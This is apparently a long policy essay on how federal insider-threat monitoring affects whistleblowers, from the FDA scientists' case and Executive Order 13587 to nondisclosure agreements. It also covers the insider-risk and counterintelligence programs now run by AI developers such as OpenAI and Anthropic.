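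The two investigations judged the monitoring differently. The House Oversight Committee and Senate Judiciary Committee staff called it unlawful where it covered communications with Congress and the Office of Special Counsel. They also objected that the FDA recorded future activity when it was supposedly investigating a past leak. The HHS Office of Inspector General declined to judge the legality because the scientists were suing. It found that the FDA had reasonable grounds to suspect a leak, and it found no evidence that anyone had aimed the software, Spector, at Congress. Spector captured those messages because it recorded everything on the screen.

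The contractors' team leader addressed the objection about timing, telling the inspector general's office that people usually send such material through personal web-based email, which leaves few traces, so a search of past activity would probably have found nothing. But the FDA could also audit who had opened files in its document system, a narrower check that does not show whom employees write to. In October 2009, after an earlier disclosure, such an audit identified Smith as the only person who had opened the relevant files without a valid reason.

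Officials never learned from the monitoring who had given documents to the newspapers. The FDA concluded that an employee had emailed companies' confidential information to unauthorized people, and it apologized to the companies. But it dated those disclosures to July or August 2010, months after the article that had prompted the search. When software records everything an employee does, officials looking for one leak can easily find other misconduct, as they did here.

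It is harder to establish whether the FDA meant to retaliate, as the scientists believed. The House Oversight Committee published a staff report, *Limitless Surveillance at the FDA* (2014), and a hearing under the same title. At the hearing, Elijah Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat, said its investigation had found no evidence of a retaliatory motive, but he complained that the committee had never formally interviewed the scientists. Darrell Issa, the Republican chairman, replied that the whistleblowers didn't trust Democratic staff to protect them. Without those interviews, the committee's failure to find evidence of a motive means less than Cummings suggested. However, agency officials asked the inspector general several times to investigate the disclosures, which people trying to hide a reprisal would not usually do.

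The inspector general's office first refused to investigate in May 2010, because it saw no evidence of a crime and thought whistleblower law might protect the disclosures. It opened an investigation that July, after the FDA sent material from the monitoring, and the Justice Department declined to prosecute. The referral therefore gave the scientists some protection through outside review, but it didn't save their jobs, because the FDA could act on the same evidence itself.

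The case shows how monitoring, the main tool of the federal insider-threat program, can affect whistleblowers even if nobody sets out to find them. It is not an example of the program itself, because the monitoring began 18 months before the executive order and the secrets belonged to companies rather than to the government. The standards now require some of what the FDA lacked, including written procedures and consultation with lawyers.

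### Guidance on monitoring whistleblowers

In June 2012 Carolyn Lerner, who led the Office of Special Counsel, sent agencies a memorandum on monitoring. VanRoekel and Bershteyn attached it to their own memorandum. Lerner wrote that monitoring "specifically designed to target protected disclosures" to her office or an inspector general was "highly problematic". She added that if an agency deliberately targeted a complaint, or even a draft of one, her office might conclude that the agency had retaliated. *Agency Takes Aim at FDA in Whistleblowing Guidance*, a report from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, described the memorandum as a warning to the FDA.

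The guidance would deter a manager who wants to read a particular employee's complaint. It does much less about software that captures every complaint by default, because it is concerned with deliberate targeting. The inspector general's office found no deliberate targeting of Congress at the FDA. The guidance also leaves out disclosures to Congress, and the congressional staff asked the office to add them. The Office of Special Counsel's *Policies* page now lists a later memorandum on the same subject, dated February 1, 2018.

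In September 2013, the FDA adopted interim rules that require a senior official to approve monitoring in writing and the chief counsel to review whether it complies with whistleblower law. The congressional staff objected that officials could still see protected messages once monitoring had begun, and recommended filtering out such messages so that nobody keeps or shares them. Filtering would help the contracts officer in the example, as long as the filter ran before an analyst read the draft.

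### Greenstein and Drake

Ilana Greenstein, the CIA officer who had complained internally about operations in Baghdad, told McClatchy that the CIA demanded to see her personal computers after she mentioned in a polygraph test that she was writing a book. She said the agency returned them months later with everything she had written deleted. She left the CIA, rewrote the book, and received the agency's permission to publish parts of it.

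Insider-threat programs can now obtain polygraph reports, so a similar remark today could reach analysts who also hold the employee's disciplinary file. But her account is unconfirmed, and an agency may have a legitimate reason to inspect a draft by someone who knows secrets. The permission she later received shows that parts of the rewritten book were harmless, but the original draft may not have been. Her account also doesn't establish that the CIA acted because of her complaints rather than the book.

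An inquiry can lead to prosecution, as it did for Thomas Drake of the NSA. The FBI searched his home in 2007, after he had told a journalist about waste at the agency, and prosecutors later charged him with keeping classified documents there, obstructing justice and lying to investigators. They did not charge him with giving secrets to anyone. Shortly before trial in June 2011, prosecutors dropped all the original charges, and Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, exceeding his authorized use of a government computer. McClatchy's short account omits the plea.

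Drake's prosecution is relevant because of the charges. Under the Espionage Act, keeping national defense documents can be a crime even if the person never passes them on, so an employee who takes papers home as proof of wrongdoing may commit the offense before making any disclosure. The federal program had no part in the prosecution, which ended four months before Obama signed the executive order. The case is also poor evidence about employees who use only internal channels, because Drake went to the press.

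### Recent audits and leak inquiries

Agencies have continued to use polygraphs to look for leakers. In a memo dated March 21, 2025, Joe Kasper, then chief of staff to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, ordered an investigation of recent unauthorized disclosures at the Pentagon and raised the possibility of polygraph tests. An inquiry like this starts from a known leak, so investigators have a better reason to question people than an analyst trying to predict a leak does. But it still affects many employees who had nothing to do with the leak, and any polygraph results can remain useful to an insider-threat program long after the inquiry ends.

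The investigation of Nathan Laatsch, the Defense Intelligence Agency employee who offered secrets to a foreign government, also started from a known act. His handwritten notes left no entry in a print log, but investigators had evidence of what he was doing and whom he wanted to reach. Those same facts would distinguish the contracts officer from a thief.

The National Insider Threat Task Force assesses agencies' whole programs against the minimum standards, and by 2024 it had assessed the progress of more than 97 agencies. On October 1, 2026, the Social Security Administration's inspector general released an audit of whether that agency's program complied with federal and agency requirements. *Social Security Administration Publishes Six New Audit Reports* (2026) gives the audit's question but not its findings.

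Compliance with the minimum standards is worth checking, since an agency that doesn't control access to its monitoring data could expose employees as badly as the FDA's contractor did. But the standards don't require programs to count false positives or record how many of the people they investigate had made a complaint. An agency's annual report must cover its accomplishments, resources, risks, goals and main obstacles. An auditor who checked only compliance could therefore miss that a program often investigates whistleblowers.

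The Social Security Administration has also had to investigate an alleged insider threat. A whistleblower said that a former software engineer for the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, planned to share data from highly sensitive Social Security databases with a private employer. AlterNet's *Social Security faces 80-year crisis after Trump employee steals data*, which relies on *Washington Post* reporting, describes an investigation that was still under way, so the headline overstates the evidence. If the allegation is true, the whistleblower gave the agency the kind of warning its insider-threat program is meant to produce.

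## The legal exemption for whistleblowers and its limits

A contracts officer who drafts a complaint on an office computer has some protection under Executive Order 13587, the program's founding document, which President Obama signed in 2011. Section 7(e) provides that the program "shall not seek to deter, detect, or mitigate" disclosures that whistleblower law permits and protects. Another section assigns the program the task of "deterring, detecting, and mitigating insider threats", so the exemption applies to all three parts of its work. It covers contractors as well as government employees. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Structural Reforms To Improve the Security of Classified Networks* (2011).

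Because section 7(e) uses the words "seek to", a breach depends on purpose. Software that records every message on a network can capture a complaint without breaching the section, as long as nobody was looking for one. The clause also exempts disclosures, not the people who make them. Program staff may not look for an employee's lawful complaint, but they can argue that the clause lets them watch the employee afterward in case of an unlawful leak.

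Under section 7(i), the order creates no right enforceable against the government in court. Presidents routinely put such clauses in executive orders, so this one is not evidence that Obama was insincere about section 7(e). But an employee who discovered that analysts had been searching for complaints to the inspector general couldn't sue under the order. That leaves enforcement to the agencies themselves and the National Insider Threat Task Force.

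### The laws behind the exemption

Section 7(e) names three statutes. The Inspector General Act of 1978 set up offices that receive complaints. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 forbids retaliation against most civil servants, but it does not cover employees of the FBI, the CIA, the NSA and other intelligence agencies. In *Whistleblower Protections*, a speech printed in the Congressional Record, Senator Charles Grassley (2014) recalled that the act he had co-written left these employees unprotected.

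The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gives intelligence employees a way to take an "urgent concern" to Congress through an inspector general. According to the Pentagon inspector general's page *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act (ICWPA)*, such a concern can be a serious abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity, a false statement to Congress, or a reprisal. Differences of opinion about public policy don't qualify.

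When Obama signed the order, intelligence employees had a lawful channel for reporting wrongdoing but little protection if a superior punished them for using it. On October 10, 2012, he tried to add that protection with Presidential Policy Directive 19, *Protecting Whistleblowers with Access to Classified Information* (White House, 2012). The directive covers reports of wrongdoing to a supervisor in the employee's direct chain of command, the head of the agency, its inspector general, the Director of National Intelligence, the inspector general of the intelligence community, or someone these officials designate. It covers a report to Congress only if the employee follows the procedures in existing statutes.

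The directive bars two kinds of retaliation. Managers at intelligence agencies may not punish an employee for a protected disclosure by firing, demoting or reassigning them, giving them a bad evaluation, or ordering a psychiatric examination. Officials at any executive agency may not take away or threaten an employee's security clearance for the same reason. The FBI is exempt from the first ban but not the second.

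An employee who loses a clearance can appeal within the agency, where the inspector general reviews whether the decision was a reprisal. The employee can then ask the intelligence community's inspector general, who may refuse, to convene a panel of three inspectors general from other agencies. If the panel finds a reprisal, it can recommend that the agency reconsider the clearance and offer reinstatement, back pay or damages. The agency head must "carefully consider" the recommendation but doesn't have to follow it. Like the executive order, the directive gives employees no right they can enforce in court.

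The process can also be slow. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that four of six inspector general offices in the intelligence community aimed to finish investigations within 180 days and that the other two had set no general target. The panel then has 180 days, and the agency head has 90 days to respond. If the investigation and the panel's review each took 180 days and the agency head took 90, the employee would wait about 15 months, probably without access to classified work.

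In *President Obama Issues Landmark Directive for National Security and Intelligence Community Whistleblowers*, Angela Canterbury welcomed the directive on behalf of POGO, which had long campaigned for such protections. She called it unprecedented but "not a panacea", and wanted Congress to protect contractors' employees and all disclosures to Congress. Grassley complained that the directive was weaker than the provisions he had written for a pending bill and had undercut support for them. Congress later added a ban on retaliation to the intelligence authorization act that Obama signed on July 7, 2014, so the protection no longer depends on a directive that a president could withdraw.

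### Where the exemption runs out

The table applies these rules to conduct that a program might notice. Its answers are interpretations of the law and the directive, and a court could disagree with some of them.

| Conduct | Does section 7(e) exempt it? | Do the rules bar retaliation? |
|---|---|---|
| Giving an inspector general classified evidence of a crime | Yes | Yes |
| Taking that evidence to Congress under the 1998 act | Yes | Yes |
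| Giving that evidence to a reporter | No | No |
| Giving a reporter unclassified evidence of waste at the Department of Education | Usually | Usually, unless a statute forbids the release |
| Giving a reporter unclassified evidence of waste at the NSA | Probably not | Not under Directive 19, since a reporter isn't a permitted recipient |
| Telling a supervisor that a project is illegal | Yes | Yes, if the belief is reasonable |
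| Telling a supervisor that a lawful project is a mistake | Probably not | Probably not |
| Printing files for a complaint not yet sent | Unclear | Unclear |

To apply the exemption, an analyst has to know what an employee disclosed, to whom, and whether the employee reasonably believed it showed wrongdoing. An alert about 200 printed pages contains none of this. The contracts officer is still drafting the complaint and hasn't disclosed anything, so the exemption may not apply yet. The Whistleblowers Blog's *No Right Without a Remedy* quotes the NSA's whistleblower coordinator on distinguishing leakers from whistleblowers: "Sometimes it's difficult to tell." An analyst may have to make that distinction from a print log alone, without speaking to the employee as a coordinator can when someone comes forward.

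The exemption also leaves out classified disclosures to the press. Steven Aftergood (2012), in *Obama Issues Directive on Intelligence Community Whistleblowers*, noted that Directive 19 doesn't authorize them either. The omission was deliberate, since section 7(e) protects only what other laws already protect. As a result, the exemption doesn't distinguish an employee who gives a reporter proof of a crime from one who gives a reporter the names of informants.

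The text of Directive 19 largely supports the Pentagon official who warned McClatchy that laws against retaliation don't stop managers from profiling whistleblowers first. The directive's list of forbidden personnel actions doesn't mention opening an inquiry, reading someone's email or keeping a file on them. The list does include a "significant change" in working conditions, and an employee might argue that surveillance was such a change, but they would first have to find out about it.

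The official was too pessimistic about the executive order itself. Section 7(e) applies before any retaliation because it forbids the program from trying to detect lawful disclosures. But employees can't enforce it, and the rules that offer them a remedy apply only after someone has punished or threatened them.

### The FBI and "registered" whistleblowers

Grassley tried to find out how the FBI applied the exemption. In a letter, he asked for its insider-threat training materials, including two titled *Betrayed* and *Game of Pawns*, by January 14, 2014. The FBI offered a briefing instead. In early April, the head of its insider-threat program met with staff for Grassley and for Patrick Leahy, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee.

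Grassley told the Senate on April 10 that the FBI had not brought the materials. The head of the program had said there was no need to worry about whistleblowers' communications, because whistleblowers had to "register" to be protected and the program would know to avoid them. The FBI officials had walked out after ten minutes. Grassley said that he had never heard of a requirement to register, and that confidentiality is sometimes a whistleblower's best protection.

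The FBI disputed this account in a July 2014 news story, *Intelligence security initiatives have chilling effect on federal whistleblowers, critics say*. A spokesman said the bureau had no plan to register whistleblowers and that there had been a misunderstanding about the nature of the briefing. He also said the FBI trained employees on whistleblowing and had an office to protect whistleblowers. The two officials who attended didn't return the reporter's calls.

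Grassley was repeating what his staff had told him, and no transcript shows what the FBI official meant by "register". The official may have been describing how an employee files a complaint with an authorized office. Leahy's staff were also present, which makes it less likely that the dispute was partisan. The FBI denied that it planned to keep a register, but that doesn't explain why its officials left when the staff asked for details.

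Whatever the official meant by the remark, analysts can deliberately avoid investigating whistleblowers only if they know who the whistleblowers are. A list would identify them, but Grassley said that registering whistleblowers would "put a target on their backs". Without a list, analysts will sometimes investigate whistleblowers by mistake.

In February 2014 James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, told senators that he wanted to monitor cleared employees' electronic behavior "on the job as well as off the job". Grassley also warned that this monitoring would probably capture whistleblowers' messages to Congress. A senior intelligence official later said there were no plans to monitor employees after hours on non-government computers. That would protect a complaint written at home, but the contracts officer's email from the office could still be monitored.

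### The 2016 appeal to an inspector general

On January 6, 2016, POGO and 21 other groups wrote to Charles McCullough, the inspector general of the intelligence community. They asked him to determine whether the insider threat program had been used improperly to target or identify whistleblowers (POGO, *22 Organizations Ask the IC IG to Investigate Insider Threat Program*, 2016). They also wanted him to lead an effort to separate whistleblowing from insider threats, according to a passage quoted in FAS's *Security Clearance Reform Gets "Re-Baselined"*.

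POGO's *Organizations Demand Investigation of Insider Threat Program* explains that the groups wrote after the journalist Kenneth Lipp reported in the Daily Beast on an internal training session. Patricia Larsen, an official in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, had presented Thomas Drake, the former NSA official, as an insider threat alongside the Fort Hood and Washington Navy Yard gunmen. According to the letter, she also applied the term to anyone who damages an organization's reputation "by exposing inside information".

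That definition is much broader than the official one, which requires harm to the security of the United States. A lawful complaint can damage an agency's reputation if the inspector general confirms it and publishes the findings. One presentation doesn't prove that analysts were investigating people on this basis, but Larsen worked for the office that helps lead the program and was teaching others what to look for.

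It is unclear whether McCullough ever answered the groups. In November 2018, the Senate Judiciary Committee released records about the intelligence agencies that provided evidence on part of the groups' complaint. Patrick Eddington (2018) wrote in *Whistleblowers* that the records proved that agencies had monitored the communications of employees and contractors trying to report wrongdoing, including messages to congressional committees. He found no public evidence that anyone responsible had lost a job or faced a criminal referral. Such monitoring would breach section 7(e) only if someone had set out to detect whistleblowing. The Food and Drug Administration's software captured scientists' messages to Congress without anyone targeting those messages. The effect on a whistleblower's confidentiality is the same whether or not the monitoring is meant to detect whistleblowing.

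### Nondisclosure agreements that omit whistleblowers' rights

Employees can't rely on protections they don't know about, and the secrecy agreements they sign may lead them to believe they have none. Grassley recounted that in 1987 the Defense Department asked Ernest Fitzgerald, who had exposed a $2.3 billion cost overrun on a military aircraft, to sign a form forbidding him to release "classifiable" information without written permission. That word covered anything the government might decide to classify later. Grassley responded with a provision in that year's spending legislation prohibiting the use of funds to enforce agreements that interfere with employees' right to inform Congress.

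Under the current version, an agency may not spend money to implement or enforce a nondisclosure agreement unless it includes a set statement that the agreement doesn't override employees' rights to communicate with Congress, report wrongdoing to an inspector general or use any other whistleblower protection.

The NSA hasn't fully complied. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of NSA's Implementation of Whistleblower Protection Provisions in Nondisclosure Agreements* (August 18, 2026) found five agreements that the agency had written for its own employees, though the NSA couldn't supply a complete list. One contained outdated whistleblower language and four contained none. Five other documents that weren't labeled as nondisclosure agreements but implied a duty of secrecy also lacked the statement. The inspector general's office had already warned the agency of possible violations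 after an inquiry from Grassley, but the agency had not made the necessary changes.

Some of these omissions matter little. The four agreements with no whistleblower language included ones for test proctors and for members of an advisory board that was no longer operating. New employees also sign two standard government forms that contain the statement, and they take whistleblower training every year. The omission from the template for electronic access agreements is more serious. Employees accept these agreements to enter especially restricted programs, and few outsiders know enough about those programs to report wrongdoing. The inspector general's office warned that people who sign the agreements may not realize they can still report concerns.

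The NSA accepted all three of the office's recommendations, including one to revise every deficient agreement. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that 75 percent of the department's agreements signed between fiscal years 2014 and 2017 also lacked the statement, according to Government Executive's *Three-Quarters of Homeland Security's Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements Fail to Comply* (2018). The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Use of Anti-gag Clauses* found violations there too. Because three agencies with different missions made the same mistake, it looks more like neglect than a plan to silence anyone, but an employee who reads only the agreement is misinformed either way.

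### The government-wide nondisclosure form

In May 2026 the Office of Personnel Management proposed a standard nondisclosure agreement that any federal agency could use. The *Confidential Government Information Nondisclosure Agreement* (2026) covers nonpublic information about "internal agency operations, personnel matters, procurement processes" and policy deliberations, if the law forbids its disclosure. The office said the agreement created no new restrictions and preserved the right to make protected disclosures.

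The office justified the agreement with a list of leaks. Some had put people in danger, such as advance word of a US raid on Venezuela and the personal details of about 4,500 immigration enforcement employees. But the list also included a news story about agencies' internal criticism of the personnel office's own plan to change performance reviews. That leak may have made officials less candid with one another, but it hardly threatened anyone's safety. The list repeated the conflation of dangerous leaks with embarrassing ones, this time in a document about unclassified information.

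Limon, quoted in OPB's *To stop leaks, the Trump administration wants federal workers to sign NDAs* (2026), feared that the form's broad wording would discourage lawful disclosures despite the exception for whistleblowers. For example, an employee with evidence of a corrupt contract would read that "procurement processes" were confidential and would need to know whistleblower law to understand why the exception applied. The advocacy group Protect Democracy (2026) argued that the agreement was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it occurs, because officials would decide what employees could reveal. Government Executive's *Watchdog* (2026) reported criticism from both parties, including Grassley.

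Members of Congress proposed two bills to limit OPM's plan to make federal employees sign nondisclosure agreements (NDAs). A September bill from Virginia Democrats would let whistleblowers sue if they were disciplined for violating NDAs (Wagner, 2026, *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs*). A November bill would deny the money needed to finish or use the agreement (Wagner, 2026, *OPM's plan to make feds sign NDAs faces new challenge*).

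The personnel office issued the final version on December 8, 2026. It made "substantial revisions" after receiving thousands of comments, according to *Trump admin signs off on NDA for federal employees* (Bogardus, 2026), and let each agency decide whether to use the form. *OPM finalizes NDA, albeit with concessions* (Wagner, 2026) reported that the office had reduced the document from a contract to a certification but that lawyers still expected it to deter whistleblowers. Agencies can make signing a condition of access to sensitive information, and employees who refuse could lose their jobs if they need that access (WDBO, *Trump administration lets agencies offer nondisclosure certification*, 2026).

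The final form preserves whistleblower protections, so the predicted harm depends on whether employees understand and trust the exception. It is too early to know whether they will. Agencies could reduce the risk by placing examples of disclosures that remain lawful next to the list of confidential subjects.

### When internal channels fail

The program's defenders have a reasonable case. Obama chose to exclude whistleblowers' lawful disclosures in the order that created the program, and he added protection against retaliation a year later. Employment lawyer R. Scott Oswald defended the administration because it distinguished employees who complain internally from those who illegally release classified information. That distinction is practical because it depends on who receives the information rather than on the employee's motive.

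Some of the internal channels have also become more independent. The NSA's director used to hire and fire the agency's inspector general. New Hampshire Public Radio reported that Robert Storch was the first NSA inspector general nominated by a president and confirmed by the Senate. An inspector general whom the director can't dismiss is better placed to investigate the director.

Oswald's distinction is fair to whistleblowers only if the internal channels work. In 2019 an intelligence employee used the 1998 act's procedure to report an alleged urgent concern, which turned out to involve President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. On September 9, the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (2019) told the leaders of the House intelligence committee that he was still trying to get direction on the complaint from the acting Director of National Intelligence, Joseph Maguire, and wrote to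 them about it again on September 17. POGO and other groups accused Maguire of departing from a clear legal process. They also criticized the president and some members of Congress for focusing on the whistleblower's identity and using retaliatory language.

Congress obtained the complaint later that month, so the channel worked, but only after a public dispute that put the whistleblower at greater risk of exposure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*, a 2022 act has since given inspectors general the sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern. This makes it harder for an intelligence director to block a complaint by disputing its legal status, but it doesn't stop a president from attacking the whistleblower.

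A channel can also fail when an inspector general accepts a complaint but handles it badly. Drake says he used the proper channels to report reprisals against him, and he received what he called a "shoddy seven-page" report, according to Common Dreams (2015). Outsiders often struggle to tell a poor investigation from a sound one that reached an unwelcome conclusion, and a whistleblower is not a neutral judge.

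That uncertainty is the best reason not to let employees release classified material whenever they believe the internal channels have failed. Some would be mistaken about the wrongdoing, and others might not understand how much damage the documents could do. These risks justify keeping such leaks illegal, but they don't justify treating the people responsible as spies. An employee who first went to an inspector general has left evidence of a purpose other than spying, and investigators should take it into account.

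Leaks also become more likely when official complaint channels fail. McClatchy reported that numerous government workers said they had gone public only after suffering retaliation for complaining internally or to Congress. Their accounts may be self-serving, but if even some are accurate, an agency that mishandles a complaint can lead someone covered by section 7(e) to leak, which its insider-threat program is supposed to prevent.

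## Insider-risk programs at AI developers

Executive Order 13587 covers classified information, so it doesn't govern how a private company guards its own secrets. But the largest AI developers have built programs that resemble the federal program, partly by hiring people from the agencies it covers. They usually call the work "insider risk" or "internal risk". They publish few of their rules, and most of what outsiders know comes from job advertisements, court papers and news reports that often rely on unnamed sources.

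### What the companies are protecting

A developer's most valuable secret is usually its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them gets the model without paying to train it. In early 2025 the US government warned that stolen weights "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously", in a notice quoted by Zafar in *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*.

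Training methods are harder to guard because a researcher can remember which data and settings made a model work and explain them to a competitor without taking a file. Companies also keep details of unreleased models secret, including their capabilities and release dates.

A company, unlike an official classifying a document, doesn't have to consider harm to national security before calling something confidential. It can apply the same label to model weights, a planned price and the results of a failed safety test, although only the weights would give a thief a working model.

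IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) summarizes a *New York Times* investigation that drew on court records and more than 20 interviews. The newspaper found that China, Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors all threatened AI companies' secrets. It also reported that the Trump administration had disbanded a Justice and Commerce Department strike force that fought technology theft, which leaves companies more dependent on their own security staff.

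### Evidence that the threat is real

In 2024 the Justice Department indicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on charges of stealing AI secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Ding's job had given him inside access. OODA Loop's *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* reports that investigators believed the thefts began in 2021.

A more recent case involves conversations instead of files. Around September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Executives often discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments there, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). On October 9, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan,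 an engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations.

The complaint alleges that cameras recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) adds that he allegedly returned on October 5 and appeared to look behind the television. That day, OpenAI's security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found a similar recorder and his wallet. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that he was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. According to a court filing, he had also used an employee AI tool to find out which executives were visiting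 Saudi Arabia. The defense has asked the public to withhold judgment, and prosecutors have yet to prove any of this in court.

OpenAI's staff first found the microphone, which software that monitors for large downloads would not have detected. Camera footage and search records then led investigators to a suspect. The Laatsch investigation followed the same order.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a third route in the filing for its November 2026 stock market listing. The company wrote that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). It also warned that governments and competitors could pressure employees after they join. Companies have a legal incentive to list every conceivable risk in such filings, so this warning is weak evidence. The statement about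 applicants is stronger evidence because it describes something that had already happened, although the company didn't say how often in the quoted passage.

These cases justify a serious security program but not a broad definition of insider threat. A company could cover all three with a rule against stealing or secretly recording its information and another against lying about one's identity, without treating disagreement with management as a warning sign.

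### Weak controls and warnings from staff

Outside researchers had been criticizing the companies' security for years. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises federal agencies, had met with insiders at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers. The firm concluded that some leading laboratories had very poor protection against espionage.

Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI employees began raising similar concerns before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022, and that staff took these concerns to senior leaders and the board. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository, so anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it quickly.

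OpenAI told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared repository doesn't contain its model weights. AsiaOne also reported that in August 2026, the month before staff found the recorder, an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure. That suggests the company was already acting on the problem, though some former employees thought it had taken too long. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because the competition is so tense.

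The employees who complained disagreed with management, which the federal lists count as a warning sign, but they wanted better protection for the company's secrets. An analyst who scored them for frustration with the organization would have flagged some of the people most worried about theft.

After the arrest, security researchers recommended tighter limits on what employees can access, according to DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*. Such limits apply to everyone in the same job and don't require judging anyone's loyalty. They can slow research, because engineers often solve problems by reading one another's code.

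### Hiring from the intelligence agencies

*The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) gives the number of people AI companies hired for counterintelligence work, which Reuters compiled from data by the labor-market tracker Revelio Labs. Anthropic hired nine people for such roles in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November. OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026. Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, hired 16 in 2026. Most salaries were between $200,000 and $500,000.

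Both AI developers therefore hired about 2.4 times as many people for these roles as in the year before, with six weeks of 2026 left. *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article about the same data on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), dates Anthropic's figure of nine to 2023 in its summary but to 2024 in its text. The counts are also a poor measure of how closely a company watches its staff, because "counterintelligence" includes people who study foreign hackers, and a company that is growing quickly will hire more of almost every kind of specialist.

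OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, on its board in 2024. In August 2025 it hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, to run corporate security. It has also hired from the CIA. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, a former NSA cybersecurity director. According to Constantin's summary of a *Financial Times* investigation, Anthropic also recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles monitoring its own staff.

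People with this experience know how foreign services recruit sources, something few software engineers know. They may also bring habits from workplaces where a press leak is often a crime and officials have long grouped leakers with spies. Their résumés alone can't show whether they apply those habits at a company. Some may have learned from the federal program's mistakes.

These programs haven't grown steadily. In 2025 OpenAI dismissed some members of its insider-risk team, whose job included keeping model weights from leaving the company. According to Zafar, OpenAI confirmed the changes to The Information, a technology news site, and said it faced a wider set of threats as it grew. The explanation is plausible, because a team trained to stop employees from copying files might not be suited to protecting offices and executives too. Outsiders can't tell whether security weakened for a time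 without knowing how many people left or who replaced them.

### How job advertisements describe the threat

According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI's advertisement for a senior global security investigator defines insider threats as coming from employees, outside attackers or suppliers, and involving computers or physical premises. The 2012 federal definition covers only people with authorized access. OpenAI's broader definition makes some practical sense, since an outsider can steal an employee's password or bribe a supplier, but it puts even more kinds of people into one category.

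The investigator is supposed to hunt for threats and piece together signals before anyone does harm. The evidence may come from computer logs, building access records, public sources or interviews with the people involved. The investigator works with human resources, lawyers, IT and, if necessary, the police. Federal insider-threat hubs do similar work and also try to predict harm.

OpenAI has also raised its requirements for insider-risk jobs. In early 2024 it wanted an investigator with at least three years of experience and offered between $140,000 and $275,000. A newer job requires at least eight years of experience and a US government security clearance, with a base salary of $230,400 to $500,000. Requiring a clearance favors people who have already worked in the federal system, although it may let the person hired receive classified warnings about foreign spies.

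Anthropic separates two kinds of work that OpenAI's definition combines. Its threat-intelligence engineers study state-backed hackers and other outside groups. Its insider-risk investigators handle alerts about staff, conduct inquiries from start to finish and hold what the advertisement calls sensitive interviews. They also investigate outside threats against employees, so part of their job is to protect the same people they may suspect.

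Anthropic's job description for the role requires investigators to use Claude to work faster. An AI system could review the false alerts in the earlier federal example for far less than 200 analysts would cost. But cheaper review gives a company less reason to set a strict threshold for alerts, so the company could end up reading the messages of many more innocent people.

Neither job advertisement, as 虎嗅网 recounts it, makes an exception for whistleblowers. Companies wouldn't normally put one in a job advertisement, so the omission is weak evidence of how investigators are told to treat whistleblowers.

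### Vetting, access and monitoring

Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. The false identities described in its filing explain why it vets personnel. Checking applicants' identities is a narrow task with a clear answer, unlike judging whether they will remain loyal.

Some security specialists want companies to screen employees much more closely. The chief security officer of Verkada, a security company, recommended that companies whose work affects national security run background, financial and social media checks, use polygraph tests where necessary, and regularly review employees' finances after hiring. These measures closely match those in the federal clearance system, but an employee who fails a company's review can't use the appeal that Directive 19 gives people with clearances.

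The companies have also divided up their buildings. OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" and keeps private meeting rooms apart from public ones, according to Constantin. Meta employees who work outside its Superintelligence Lab can't enter the lab's building, and even senior vice presidents need approval to visit. Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* describes fingerprint checks at OpenAI and computer systems with no connection to outside networks. Disconnecting a computer protects model weights well because a thief would have to reach the machine in person.

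Both companies' investigators are expected to know three kinds of monitoring software. One gathers security logs from across the company, another detects sensitive data leaving it, and a third flags people whose behavior has suddenly changed, much as the FBI compares employees with their own past habits. AI researchers may be especially hard to judge this way, since a new experiment can suddenly require huge amounts of data.

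OpenAI and other companies also teach staff about spies who use romantic relationships to get information, according to The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026). Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that an approach may begin at a conference or on a dating app. Ma lists warning signs such as a relationship that moves unusually fast, repeated questions about sensitive business and encouragement to keep secrets.

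These signs describe the conduct of the person approaching an employee, so they are fairer to employees than a list of moods. They can still lead a program to flag a whistleblower, because a reporter getting to know a source also asks repeated questions about sensitive business, and both have reasons to keep the conversations secret.

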